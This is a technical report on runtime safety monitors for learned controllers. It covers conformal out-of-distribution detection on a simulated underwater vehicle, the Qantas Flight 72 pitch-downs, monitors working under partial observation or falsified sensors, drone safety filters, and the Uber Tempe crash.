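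## Detecting unfamiliar inputs on an underwater vehicle

One monitor in the taxiing aircraft's guard compared the network's input with the network's training data. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, also working in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, built several monitors of this kind. They used some on a simulated underwater vehicle and measured most of the error rates in a driving simulator. Such a monitor learns from examples of normal operation and needs no list of hazards, so it might raise an alarm about something nobody anticipated.

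### The vehicle and its learned components

The vehicle is based on the BlueROV2, a small underwater robot with six thrusters. Its main task is to follow a pipeline on the seabed with sonar while avoiding obstacles. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes the software as ready for the real vehicle too, but the experiments in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) took place in simulation. In 2023, the university released its design tools in *AbLECPS*, with the vehicle as an example.

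| Learned component | Input | Output | Check on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline detector | Images from side-scanning sonar | Position of the pipe | A monitor compares the images with the training data |
| Sonar filter | Noisy distances from the forward sonar | Cleaner distances to obstacles | A separate program checks whether the commanded heading leads to a collision |
| Thruster fault detector | Thruster commands, thruster speeds and commanded turn | Which thruster is weak, and by how much | A monitor accepts or rejects the diagnosis |

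When sonar images become less familiar, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed. If they become even less familiar, it stops updating its estimate of the pipe's position. Once the images look normal again, it resumes updating the estimate and speeds up. If it loses the pipe for two minutes, it circles until it finds the pipe again.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

The monitors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new input with a set of known examples. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply it as follows:

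1. They set aside part of the data as a **calibration set** and train the monitor on the rest.
2. They choose a **nonconformity score**, a number that should be larger the less an input resembles the training data. One version uses a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.
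3. They calculate and store the scores of all calibration images.
4. During operation, the monitor calculates the score of each new image and converts it into a **p-value**, the share of scores that are at least as large.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images, and 4 of them have scores at least as large as the new one. Counting the new image itself:

p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5/100 = 0.05

Cai and Koutsoukos do not add 1 to the numerator and denominator, so their p-value here would be 4/99 ≈ 0.04. With the 2,040 calibration images in their main test, the difference is negligible, except that an image stranger than all of them gets a p-value of exactly zero.

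If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five highest, so a monitor that triggers at p ≤ 0.05 raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar images. This rate holds for any score, even one that can't distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The rate of missed detections has no such limit, because a poor score can give unfamiliar images values typical of familiar ones.

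A false alarm rate of 5% per image is far too high for a vehicle. At 10 images per second, the vehicle would average one false alarm every two seconds, or 150 in a five-minute mission.

### Combining evidence from many images

The monitor therefore checks for a run of small p-values. It computes a factor, ε × p^(ε−1), for each p-value p, where ε is between 0 and 1, and multiplies the factors together. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, which is above 1 only when p is below 0.25. Ten p-values of 0.05 in a row give a product of 2.236¹⁰ ≈ 3,125. One p-value of 0.05 followed by nine of 0.5 gives about 0.1, so a single odd image has little effect.

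For familiar inputs with independent p-values, the average value of this product stays at 1, which makes it a martingale. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the mission lasts. Four p-values of 0.05 in a row are enough to take it to 25. Cai and Koutsoukos average the product over all values of ε, so they do not have to choose one:

M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1)) × (εp₂^(ε−1)) × … × (εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

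One version of the monitor then keeps a running total S of the logarithm of M, minus an allowance δ for each image:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

In one configuration, δ is 6 and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 156. If log M stays at 20, S grows by 14 per image and passes the threshold after 12 images. If log M is 20 for a single image and then returns to zero, S is back at zero three images later.

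The weak point is the assumption that the p-values are independent. Successive images from a moving vehicle are nearly identical, so one harmless oddity can produce many small p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos try to avoid this by generating several reconstructions of each image and combining their p-values, but the reconstructions all share that image's oddities. In one simulated drive in normal weather, a speed-limit sign lowered the p-values until the car had passed it. The alarm threshold is therefore set by tuning, and the 1-in-20 limit does not hold for the real monitor.

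### Detection rates, delays and computing cost

The main test used a simulated car whose network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. The network had trained only in light rain. During one run in heavier rain, the error in its distance estimate grew to almost 11 m and the car crashed.

Across 200 runs, the monitors detected all 92 in which the rain became heavier than in training. They raised false alarms in zero to two of the other 108, depending on the settings. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 images, or about 0.6 to 1 second. A car at 95 km/h travels 26 m in one second.

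These results are less conclusive than they look. An example run lasted seven seconds, so 108 such runs amount to about 13 minutes of driving. A monitor averaging 14 false alarms an hour would have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. The researchers also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images, apparently using the same runs.

The reconstruction monitor took 19 ms per image with five reconstructions, 37 ms with ten and 75 ms with twenty. A new image arrived every 50 ms, so the version with twenty reconstructions was too slow on the test computer. A second type of monitor, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of the training data, took about 2 ms. The distance network itself took about 4 ms.

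In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) tested other changes besides rain. They compared the plain reconstruction score with one that gives more weight to the pixels that influence the network's output.

| Change from training | Missed with plain score | Missed with weighted score |
|---|---|---|
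| Heavier rain | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Car ahead is twice the usual size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Training contained no distances of 15–45 m | 11–14 of 50 | 2–3 of 50 |

The weighted score missed fewer of the untrained distances, but it raised false alarms in three or four of 50 normal runs, where the plain score had raised none.

A test on airport images was harder. The monitor, trained on aircraft and ground vehicles, had to flag people as unfamiliar. Koutsoukos reports an area under the curve of about 0.85 in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. This means the monitor would rank an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one about 85% of the time.

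Newer work on robots controls false alarms over a whole task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) limits the probability that a successful run triggers any alarm. For a two-armed robot, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest smoothed score from each run and sets the threshold using only normal runs. With 99 normal runs, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores gives a false alarm in about one new normal run in twenty, a large improvement on 150 false alarms per mission.

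The guarantee still holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes. Worn hardware, drifting sensors or a new environment can make them differ. *SentryVLA* (2026) therefore claims a formal guarantee only for individual candidate actions under calibration conditions, and treats its score on physical robots as an empirical warning signal.

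### Checking a diagnosis before acting on it

The vehicle's thruster fault detector sorts each reading into one of 22 classes. Twenty describe a weakness in one of the four horizontal thrusters, one covers the two vertical thrusters, and one is normal operation. The monitor checks a diagnosis using a second network that places similar readings close together. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) tested this technique on a wall-following robot, recorded voices and traffic signs in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*.

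The monitor calculates a p-value for every class. **Credibility** is the p-value of the class that the fault detector chose, and **confidence** is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class. A reading that fits no class has low credibility and high confidence, because all its p-values are low. After tuning, the monitor accepts a diagnosis if:

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

With a credibility of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.95, the result is about 0.26 and the monitor accepts. With 0.02 and 0.99, it is −0.28 and the monitor rejects.

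If the monitor accepts a diagnosis of a mild fault, the software reduces the paired thruster's strength to match the faulty one so that the vehicle steers straight. For a severe fault, it switches off both thrusters.

In test missions with sharp turns, the fault detector alone was right 84% of the time, so about 160 of every 1,000 diagnoses were wrong. The percentages that Stojcsics and colleagues report imply that the monitor rejected about 112 of these and accepted 48, while also rejecting 14 correct ones. Filtering by the network's own confidence score worked much worse. With a threshold of 99%, it rejected 81% of all diagnoses, most of them correct.

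Without a response to the faults, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of 60 missions. With the detector and monitor, it adjusted its thrusters after 2.4 seconds on average, and only two of the 20 fault classes still made it fail every time. The average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 m to about 2 m. The paper gives 1.63 m, but that average leaves out the two classes that always caused failure.

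### Updating the risk during a mission

The DARPA programme wanted assurance cases that a computer could re-evaluate during operation. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues call these "dynamic" in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. For example, the claim that the underwater vehicle can steer around obstacles becomes weaker when a thruster fails.

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) converts such evidence into an estimated collision rate. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the corresponding claim in the assurance case no longer holds, and the vehicle can switch to a contingency plan such as surfacing.

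The estimate starts from a diagram of how an accident develops. For the underwater vehicle, the threat is an obstacle within 30 m, and the central event is an obstacle within 5 m. Barriers, such as the avoidance software, can stop the threat from becoming the central event or the central event from becoming a collision. The update rule is:

R(central event | s) = sum over threats of R(threat | s) × product of (1 − P(barrier works | s))

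R(collision | s) = R(central event | s) × product of (1 − P(barrier works | s))

R is the collision rate per minute, so the chance of a collision within T minutes is 1 − e^(−RT). The state s contains the known faults, the environment and the monitors' outputs, so a new monitor reading changes the probabilities. The first product covers the barriers before the central event, and the second covers those after it.

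The following calculation assumes that the vehicle meets one obstacle per minute and that an emergency stop prevents half of the collisions that avoidance fails to prevent.

| State | Avoidance works | Collisions per minute | Chance within one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 5% |
| Weak thruster | 40% | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 26% |
| After rebalancing | 70% | 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 14% |

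Hartsell and colleagues report a similar pattern in a simulated mission. When one thruster fell to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software rebalanced the thrusters. They had not yet validated these underwater estimates over many runs.

More evidence came from 608 runs of a simulated car. The updated estimates predicted the number of collisions better than a fixed rate did, even though the fixed rate was calculated afterwards from the same runs. The improvement was modest. On average, the updated estimates gave each run's actual outcome a probability about 5% higher than the fixed rate did. Estimates above one collision per minute were too high.

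The risk calculation took only 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supplied its inputs raised the computing time per cycle from 24 to 217 ms. This increase is far above the 50% overhead that Neema suggested for the programme's first phase.

The method also assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known. An undetected cause, such as a net around the vehicle, could make both avoidance and the emergency stop fail, and the method would then underestimate the risk. It estimates each barrier's chance of working from simulations of listed conditions, as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2) for a barrier that fails k times in n simulations. For a listed condition that nobody has simulated, this gives 50%, however dangerous the condition is.

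### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

In another driving test, Cai and Koutsoukos used black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitor flagged all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. If every alarm had stopped the car, 36 of the stops would have been unnecessary. The researchers do not resolve how to distinguish the runs that crashed from those that didn't using the images alone.

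In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai lists three explanations for an alarm on a single input, none of which implies danger: a rare but normal example, something truly new, or training examples that break the method's statistical assumptions. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give a related example of a pipeline-following vehicle whose safety proof assumes accurate distances to obstacles. An error in those distances has no effect while the vehicle detects no obstacle, so they propose monitoring only the assumptions that matter in the current situation.

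Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. When a robot's laser passes through a glass wall, the reading looks like an ordinary empty corridor. Underwater, a strong current could push the vehicle towards a rock while every sonar image looks normal.

A monitor can catch danger in familiar conditions only by predicting what will happen next. Vanderbilt's vehicle has a monitor that calculates where the commanded heading could take it. If the result is unsafe, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and rises straight to the surface. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Musau (2022) bases monitors of this kind on the Simplex architecture. The calculation averaged about 7 to 20 ms on a model race car with a small onboard computer. Like Black-Box Simplex, this monitor needs an accurate model and cannot avoid obstacles missing from its data.

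An alarm about an unfamiliar input also doesn't determine what the guard should do. The thruster software treats a rejected diagnosis as normal operation, which prevents it from switching off healthy thrusters by mistake. But its fault classes cover only one weak horizontal thruster at a time, so if weed tangled two, the readings might fit no class. The monitor would then be right to reject the diagnosis, but the software would treat the vehicle as operating normally despite the fault.

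Surfacing can also be unsafe, for example under a ship or ice. Ruchkin and colleagues note that a good response requires finding out why confidence has dropped, which they leave to future research. Even a correct diagnosis may not prevent failure. The two fault classes that still made the vehicle fail were severe rear-thruster faults, and the software had identified them within about two seconds.

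These monitors can therefore warn of some hazards that nobody listed, but only if the hazard changes the sensor data in a way that raises the score. In the formation flight, a camera monitor might detect a loose panel that was missing from the hazard analysis. The guard would still have no basis for choosing whether the aircraft should climb, turn or hold its course.

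## Qantas Flight 72: a protection function acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, a guard on a Qantas Airbus A330 pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At least 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously. This was a false alarm in the sense used for Auto GCAS, but here the intervention itself caused the injuries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs the accident from flight recordings and the manufacturer's simulations.

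### What the protection does

A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes too large, and it then loses much of its lift. On an A330 in cruise the angle is typically 2° to 3°. Computers on this aircraft translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and two of their functions lower the nose when the angle gets too high:

- **High angle-of-attack protection** prevents a stall. In the conditions of this flight, it could move the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by up to 4°.
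- **Anti pitch-up compensation** counters the aircraft's tendency to raise its nose further at high speed and high angle of attack. It could add up to 6°.

Pilots cannot use the sidestick to counteract these functions while they are active. The functions get the angle of attack from three separate units, each with its own sensor. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. Each unit sends its value to all three main flight control computers.

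### The two pitch-downs

At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew received a stream of cautions along with brief stall and overspeed warnings. The nose dropped two minutes after the fault began.

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12:42:27 | 12:45:08 |
| Largest nose-down elevator position | 10.3° | 5.4° |
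| Lowest pitch | 8.4° below the horizon | 3.5° below the horizon |
| Lowest vertical load near the aircraft's centre | −0.80 g | +0.20 g |
| Height lost | 690 ft in 23 s | 400 ft in 15 s |
| Time without response to the sidestick | about 1.8 s | about 2.8 s |

In level flight the vertical load is 1 g. When it falls below zero, people without seat belts rise towards the ceiling. At the back of the cabin the load probably fell below −1.2 g. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and at least 23 were out of their seats. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

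The captain pulled back on the sidestick about a second after each pitch-down began, but this had no immediate effect. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

### How false spikes passed the checks

The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and applied three rules:

1. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change.
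2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the middle of the three values, they held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any sensor differed too much for more than one second, they rejected its unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers used the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting how much it could jump. A false spike at that moment went straight into the calculation. The table shows the simulation that reproduced the first pitch-down.

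| Time after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Computers' action | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | Average the two | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | Detect the spike and start the hold | 2.3° |
| Under 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continue the hold; the spike was too short for rejection | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | End the hold and accept the new average | 26° |
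| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Let the average fall at the limited rate | Falling from 26° |

The jump came from averaging the two values, (50.6 + 2.3)/2 ≈ 26°. The rate limit, meant to keep out sudden errors, then prolonged this error. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold, but the angle used stayed above the trigger threshold for about 1.8 seconds.

Both functions responded to the 26° value as their designers intended, and lowering the nose would have been correct if the wing had really been at that angle. The simulated response, 4° from one function and 6° from the other, matched the recorded elevator movement. Above 30°, the computers would have switched to a mode without high angle-of-attack protection. A larger spike, of 58°, would have pushed the average past that limit and caused a milder pitch-down.

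The second pitch-down needed a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two holds. This pitch-down was weaker than the first because the computers changed mode partway through, which left only the 6° function.

The fault usually had no effect because the spikes had to be precisely timed to make the aircraft pitch down. The flight recorder recorded more than 40 spikes from sensor 1, but the aircraft pitched down only twice. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, sending false data for about 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path.

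### Why redundancy and voting did not help

The faulty unit probably labelled some other measurement as an angle of attack. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the error. The unit's self-tests flagged its data on the aircraft's motion as invalid, but the unit kept sending the false air data as valid. Its range check ran too early in the processing to catch the error, and the false angle of 50.6° was within the permitted range anyway.

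A plain median would have ignored the spike, since the median of 50.6°, 2.3° and 2.3° is 2.3°. The computers used the median for most other quantities. Airbus avoided it for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit side by side, so when the aircraft flies slightly sideways they can both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the correct sensor 1. Something similar happened on an A340 test flight in December 1991, when the computers rejected the correct unit. The redesign that followed introduced the 1.2-second hold, which created the gap that let the spike through.

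Having three computers did not help either, because all of them applied the same rules to the same data. After the first pitch-down, control passed from computer 1 to computer 2, which then commanded the second pitch-down. Each computer had two channels that checked each other's results. The results disagreed because the channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, but by the time they did, the nose was already going down.

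The crew could have prevented the accident only by switching off the air data from unit 1. They received no message to do so and had no indication that the false warnings could affect the flight controls. By December 2008, Airbus had issued a procedure for this fault. When the fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that month, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down.

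### Why the design analysis missed the pattern

Airbus's safety assessment had listed a false pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and classified it as "hazardous", the level below "catastrophic". But Airbus identified only one possible cause, two units sending false angle-of-attack data at once, and calculated its probability as below one in a billion per flight hour.

The pattern that caused the accident escaped several kinds of analysis:

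- **Known failures.** The manufacturer of the unit had listed the ways it could fail, and repeated false spikes were not among them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience any one flight had very few.
- **Reasoning about a single fault.** Airbus had considered spikes from one unit and concluded that the new rules could handle them.
- **Tests.** Engineers tested the situation that had prompted the redesign and repeated older tests. They had no reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected a problem.

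The ATSB concludes that systematically checking different inputs in each mode, particularly at the transitions between modes, would probably have exposed the gap. Such a check is impractical for a whole flight control system but more realistic for one small, safety-critical rule that engineers have just changed.

The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 0.36 per ten million hours, which is below the certification limit of one per ten million for a hazardous failure. But a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. Even if the true rate were 1.7 per ten million hours, above the limit, there would be a 5% chance of seeing one event or none in that time.

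The later software still averages sensors 1 and 2 but no longer has the 1.2-second hold. It also checks each angle for oscillation and rejects an erratic source for the rest of the flight, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. Qantas had installed an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

### When two states look the same

On Flight 72, the data contained the correct answer. Recent theory addresses the harder case where a monitor's readings are not enough to determine whether an action is safe.

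*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls an action **viable** if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the fallback able to work. Before each decision, the monitor produces a **certified set** of actions, which may be empty. The **no-bypass** rule requires the machine to either take an action from this set or use the fallback.

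They prove that a limit on the risk of taking a non-viable action holds for every possible main controller only if it limits the chance that the certified set contains any non-viable action at all. Checking proposals one at a time is not enough. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous proposals, and the controller keeps trying until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through after ten dangerous proposals is:

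1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

After 50 proposals it is 92%. If the rule for accepting actions is a fixed calculation, as on the A330, all the statistical risk comes from estimating the state.

No rule can remove that risk if two states produce the same readings but require different actions. Suppose three angle-of-attack sensors read 26°, 26° and 2°. In one state, the wing is near a stall and the third sensor has failed, so the guard must lower the nose. In the other, the aircraft is flying normally and two sensors share the same error, so the guard must do nothing. If the guard lowers the nose with probability p whenever it gets these readings, it fails with probability 1 − p in the first state and p in the second, and these add up to 1 whatever the value of p.

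Wan and colleagues' general condition also covers states that produce slightly different readings:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the risk of certifying a non-viable action, and β is the chance that the monitor fails to allow the useful one. The term δ measures how much the two states' readings differ statistically, from 0 (identical) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). With δ = 0.1, a monitor that keeps ᾱ to 1% must withhold the useful action at least 89% of the time. Improving on this requires better information, rather than more computing power or a cleverer rule.

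### How many false sensors a monitor can tolerate

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks how many measurements an attacker can falsify before a monitor loses its guarantee. The paper considers a mobile phone network run by a learned controller, where many measurements come from handsets an attacker could own.

The condition is called **2q-sparse observability**. If an attacker controls q measurements, the monitor can keep the system safe only if the remaining measurements still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q are removed. Without measurement noise, this condition is also sufficient.

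The factor of two arises because the attacker can alter the readings in either state. Suppose states A and B, one safe and one unsafe, differ in only 2q measurements. In state A, the attacker changes q of these to their values in B. In state B, the attacker changes the other q to their values in A. Both states then produce the same readings, so any monitor must either interrupt a safe system or miss an unsafe one.

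When all the sensors measure the same quantity, the condition requires at least 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q false ones, so three sensors can tolerate one false value but not two. Flight 72 had one false sensor out of three, so the computers had enough information to tolerate it, but their rules did not use that information properly. Sideways flight is harder to handle because two of the three sensors can be wrong at the same time. A monitor then needs other information, such as the aircraft's recent motion.

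The monitor only needs to know whether the system is safe, not its whole state. In Al-Eryani's example network, checking only for safety raises the number of false measurements the monitor can tolerate from one to two if the limit concerns overload in individual cells, and to three if it concerns total load. If three counters are trusted, meaning the attacker cannot influence them, the number rises from two to six.

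A monitor that lacks enough information can avoid missing danger by intervening whenever its readings are consistent with an unsafe state. However, an attacker who can push the system close to the trigger can then force the fallback at will. In a phone network with a safe fallback, an unnecessary intervention makes service worse, whereas on the A330 it caused the accident.

### Drones with degraded satellite navigation

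*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests two ways to guard a learned controller when its position data is unreliable. In each run, about 65 small drones flew fixed routes in a simulated city and avoided each other only by changing speed. Every second, the controller chose to slow down, hold speed or accelerate. The paper defines a near-collision as two drones coming within 100 m of each other.

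The researchers scaled the navigation error from R = 0, with no error, to R = 1, with errors of up to 60 m along each horizontal axis and 2 m/s in speed. The errors were chosen to hide danger, for example by making drones seem further apart. Headings remained correct. Both guards assumed a maximum error and calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data:

- The **action filter** checked the controller's command against a one-second-ahead version of the barrier condition used in safety filters. It replaced a failing command with the closest one that passed.
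- The **observation filter** gave the dangerous situation to the controller as its input and left the command alone.

For example, if two drones appear 200 m apart along one axis and the assumed error is 42 m for each drone, the observation filter shows the controller a gap of 116 m.

The action filter did not measurably change the number of near-collisions. The observation filter reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged across error levels. The table gives results for an assumed maximum of R = 0.7.

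| Actual error R | Near-collisions per run, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

At least one action passed the action filter's test in all but a negligible share of decisions, so a lack of options does not explain the filter's failure. The filter overrode relatively few commands when the assumed maximum error, R, was 0.7 or less. When R was 1, it overrode almost every command if the actual error was small, and still did not improve safety.

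Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter's short horizon. The controller had learned to resolve encounters over many steps, and a test that looks one second ahead can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. This is plausible, especially since giving more weight to closing speed made the action filter worse, but the experiment does not isolate the horizon as the cause. The filter also used a hand-designed formula, was added after training, and had only three commands to choose from. A filter trained together with the controller might do better.

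Each result comes from 100 runs, so the reduction at R = 1, from about 67 near-collisions to eight, is convincing. The increase without navigation errors, from about two to eight, is less certain, because an increase at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time if the filter had no effect.

### Remedies and their prices

Independent sensors address the problem directly because they add information. Tolerating two false sensors of the same kind takes five sensors, which adds weight and maintenance, and even five can fail together if they share a cause such as ice. A different kind of measurement is often more useful. For example, the ATSB notes that the A330's computers could have compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. But every additional check makes the software more complex and can introduce new errors, as the 1991 redesign did.

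Worst-case bounds need no new hardware, but someone has to choose the bound. In the drone experiment, a bound that was too small failed to prevent most near-collisions, while one that was too large caused more of them when navigation was good. The bounds also slow traffic, an effect the researchers did not measure. The observation filter provides no formal guarantee because it relies on the controller to respond well to the situation it is shown.

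The approach works best when erring in one direction is clearly safer. For example, treating another drone as closer than it is usually does little harm. Angle of attack has no safer direction, because assuming the highest plausible value pushes the nose down in normal flight, while assuming the lowest leaves a real stall uncorrected.

Limiting a guard's authority reduces the harm it can do when its information is wrong. On the A330, the two functions together could move the elevators by only 10°. Below 500 feet, the high angle-of-attack protection acted only after the angle had stayed high for two seconds, and the other function did not operate at low speed. ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed an aircraft. A two-second wait in cruise would probably have prevented the protection from contributing to the first pitch-down, since the false angle lasted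 1.8 seconds, but it would also have delayed the response to a real stall.

Auto GCAS switches off when it cannot rely on its sensors, because it is required to do no harm. The revised A330 software is less strict and rejects only the erratic source, which reduces redundancy for the rest of the flight. If the two remaining sensors later disagree, the computers can detect the conflict but cannot determine from those two readings which one is right.

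## Self-driving cars: the Tempe and San Francisco crashes

A guard can also cause harm by withholding action or by using a fallback unsuited to the situation. In Tempe, Arizona, the software of a self-driving test car detected an imminent collision, then suppressed emergency braking for one second. In San Francisco, a driverless car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over while she was underneath it.

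### Tempe: the last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental self-driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

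The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and started a new prediction.

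| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
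| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
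| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had therefore detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash. She was walking across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

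Uber knew that people crossing away from crosswalks were a hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported such crossings, and it trained operators to deal with them.

### The one-second suppression

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert when it began.

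After the one-second delay, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber introduced the suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, which is a reasonable concern in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not link these to false alarms. The NTSB accepts that a short suppression can make technical sense in an experimental system, but it criticises Uber for combining the suppression with a design that did not brake for unavoidable collisions, and for having too few other protections.

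Removing the suppression alone would probably not have prevented the crash, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact at that time. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². A rough calculation from these figures gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph without the suppression, compared with the actual 39 mph.

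Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking force, the brakes would have reached full strength in 0.35 seconds, and the car would have hit the woman at a little over 20 mph, with about a third of the kinetic energy it actually had. The slow build-up of braking therefore mattered as well as the suppression.

The operator was the main fallback in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

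Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. According to research cited by the NTSB, people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails. The operator therefore became a less reliable fallback as the software improved.

An alert at the start of the suppression would have come too late for most drivers to respond. Drivers typically need up to about 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead, according to research cited in a report that Cruise (2024) filed after the San Francisco crash. A fallback that relies on a human therefore has to be triggered earlier than an automatic one, and the Volvo already had a system that could provide that earlier trigger.

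### Volvo's disabled braking system

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set City Safety to switch off whenever the self-driving software was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

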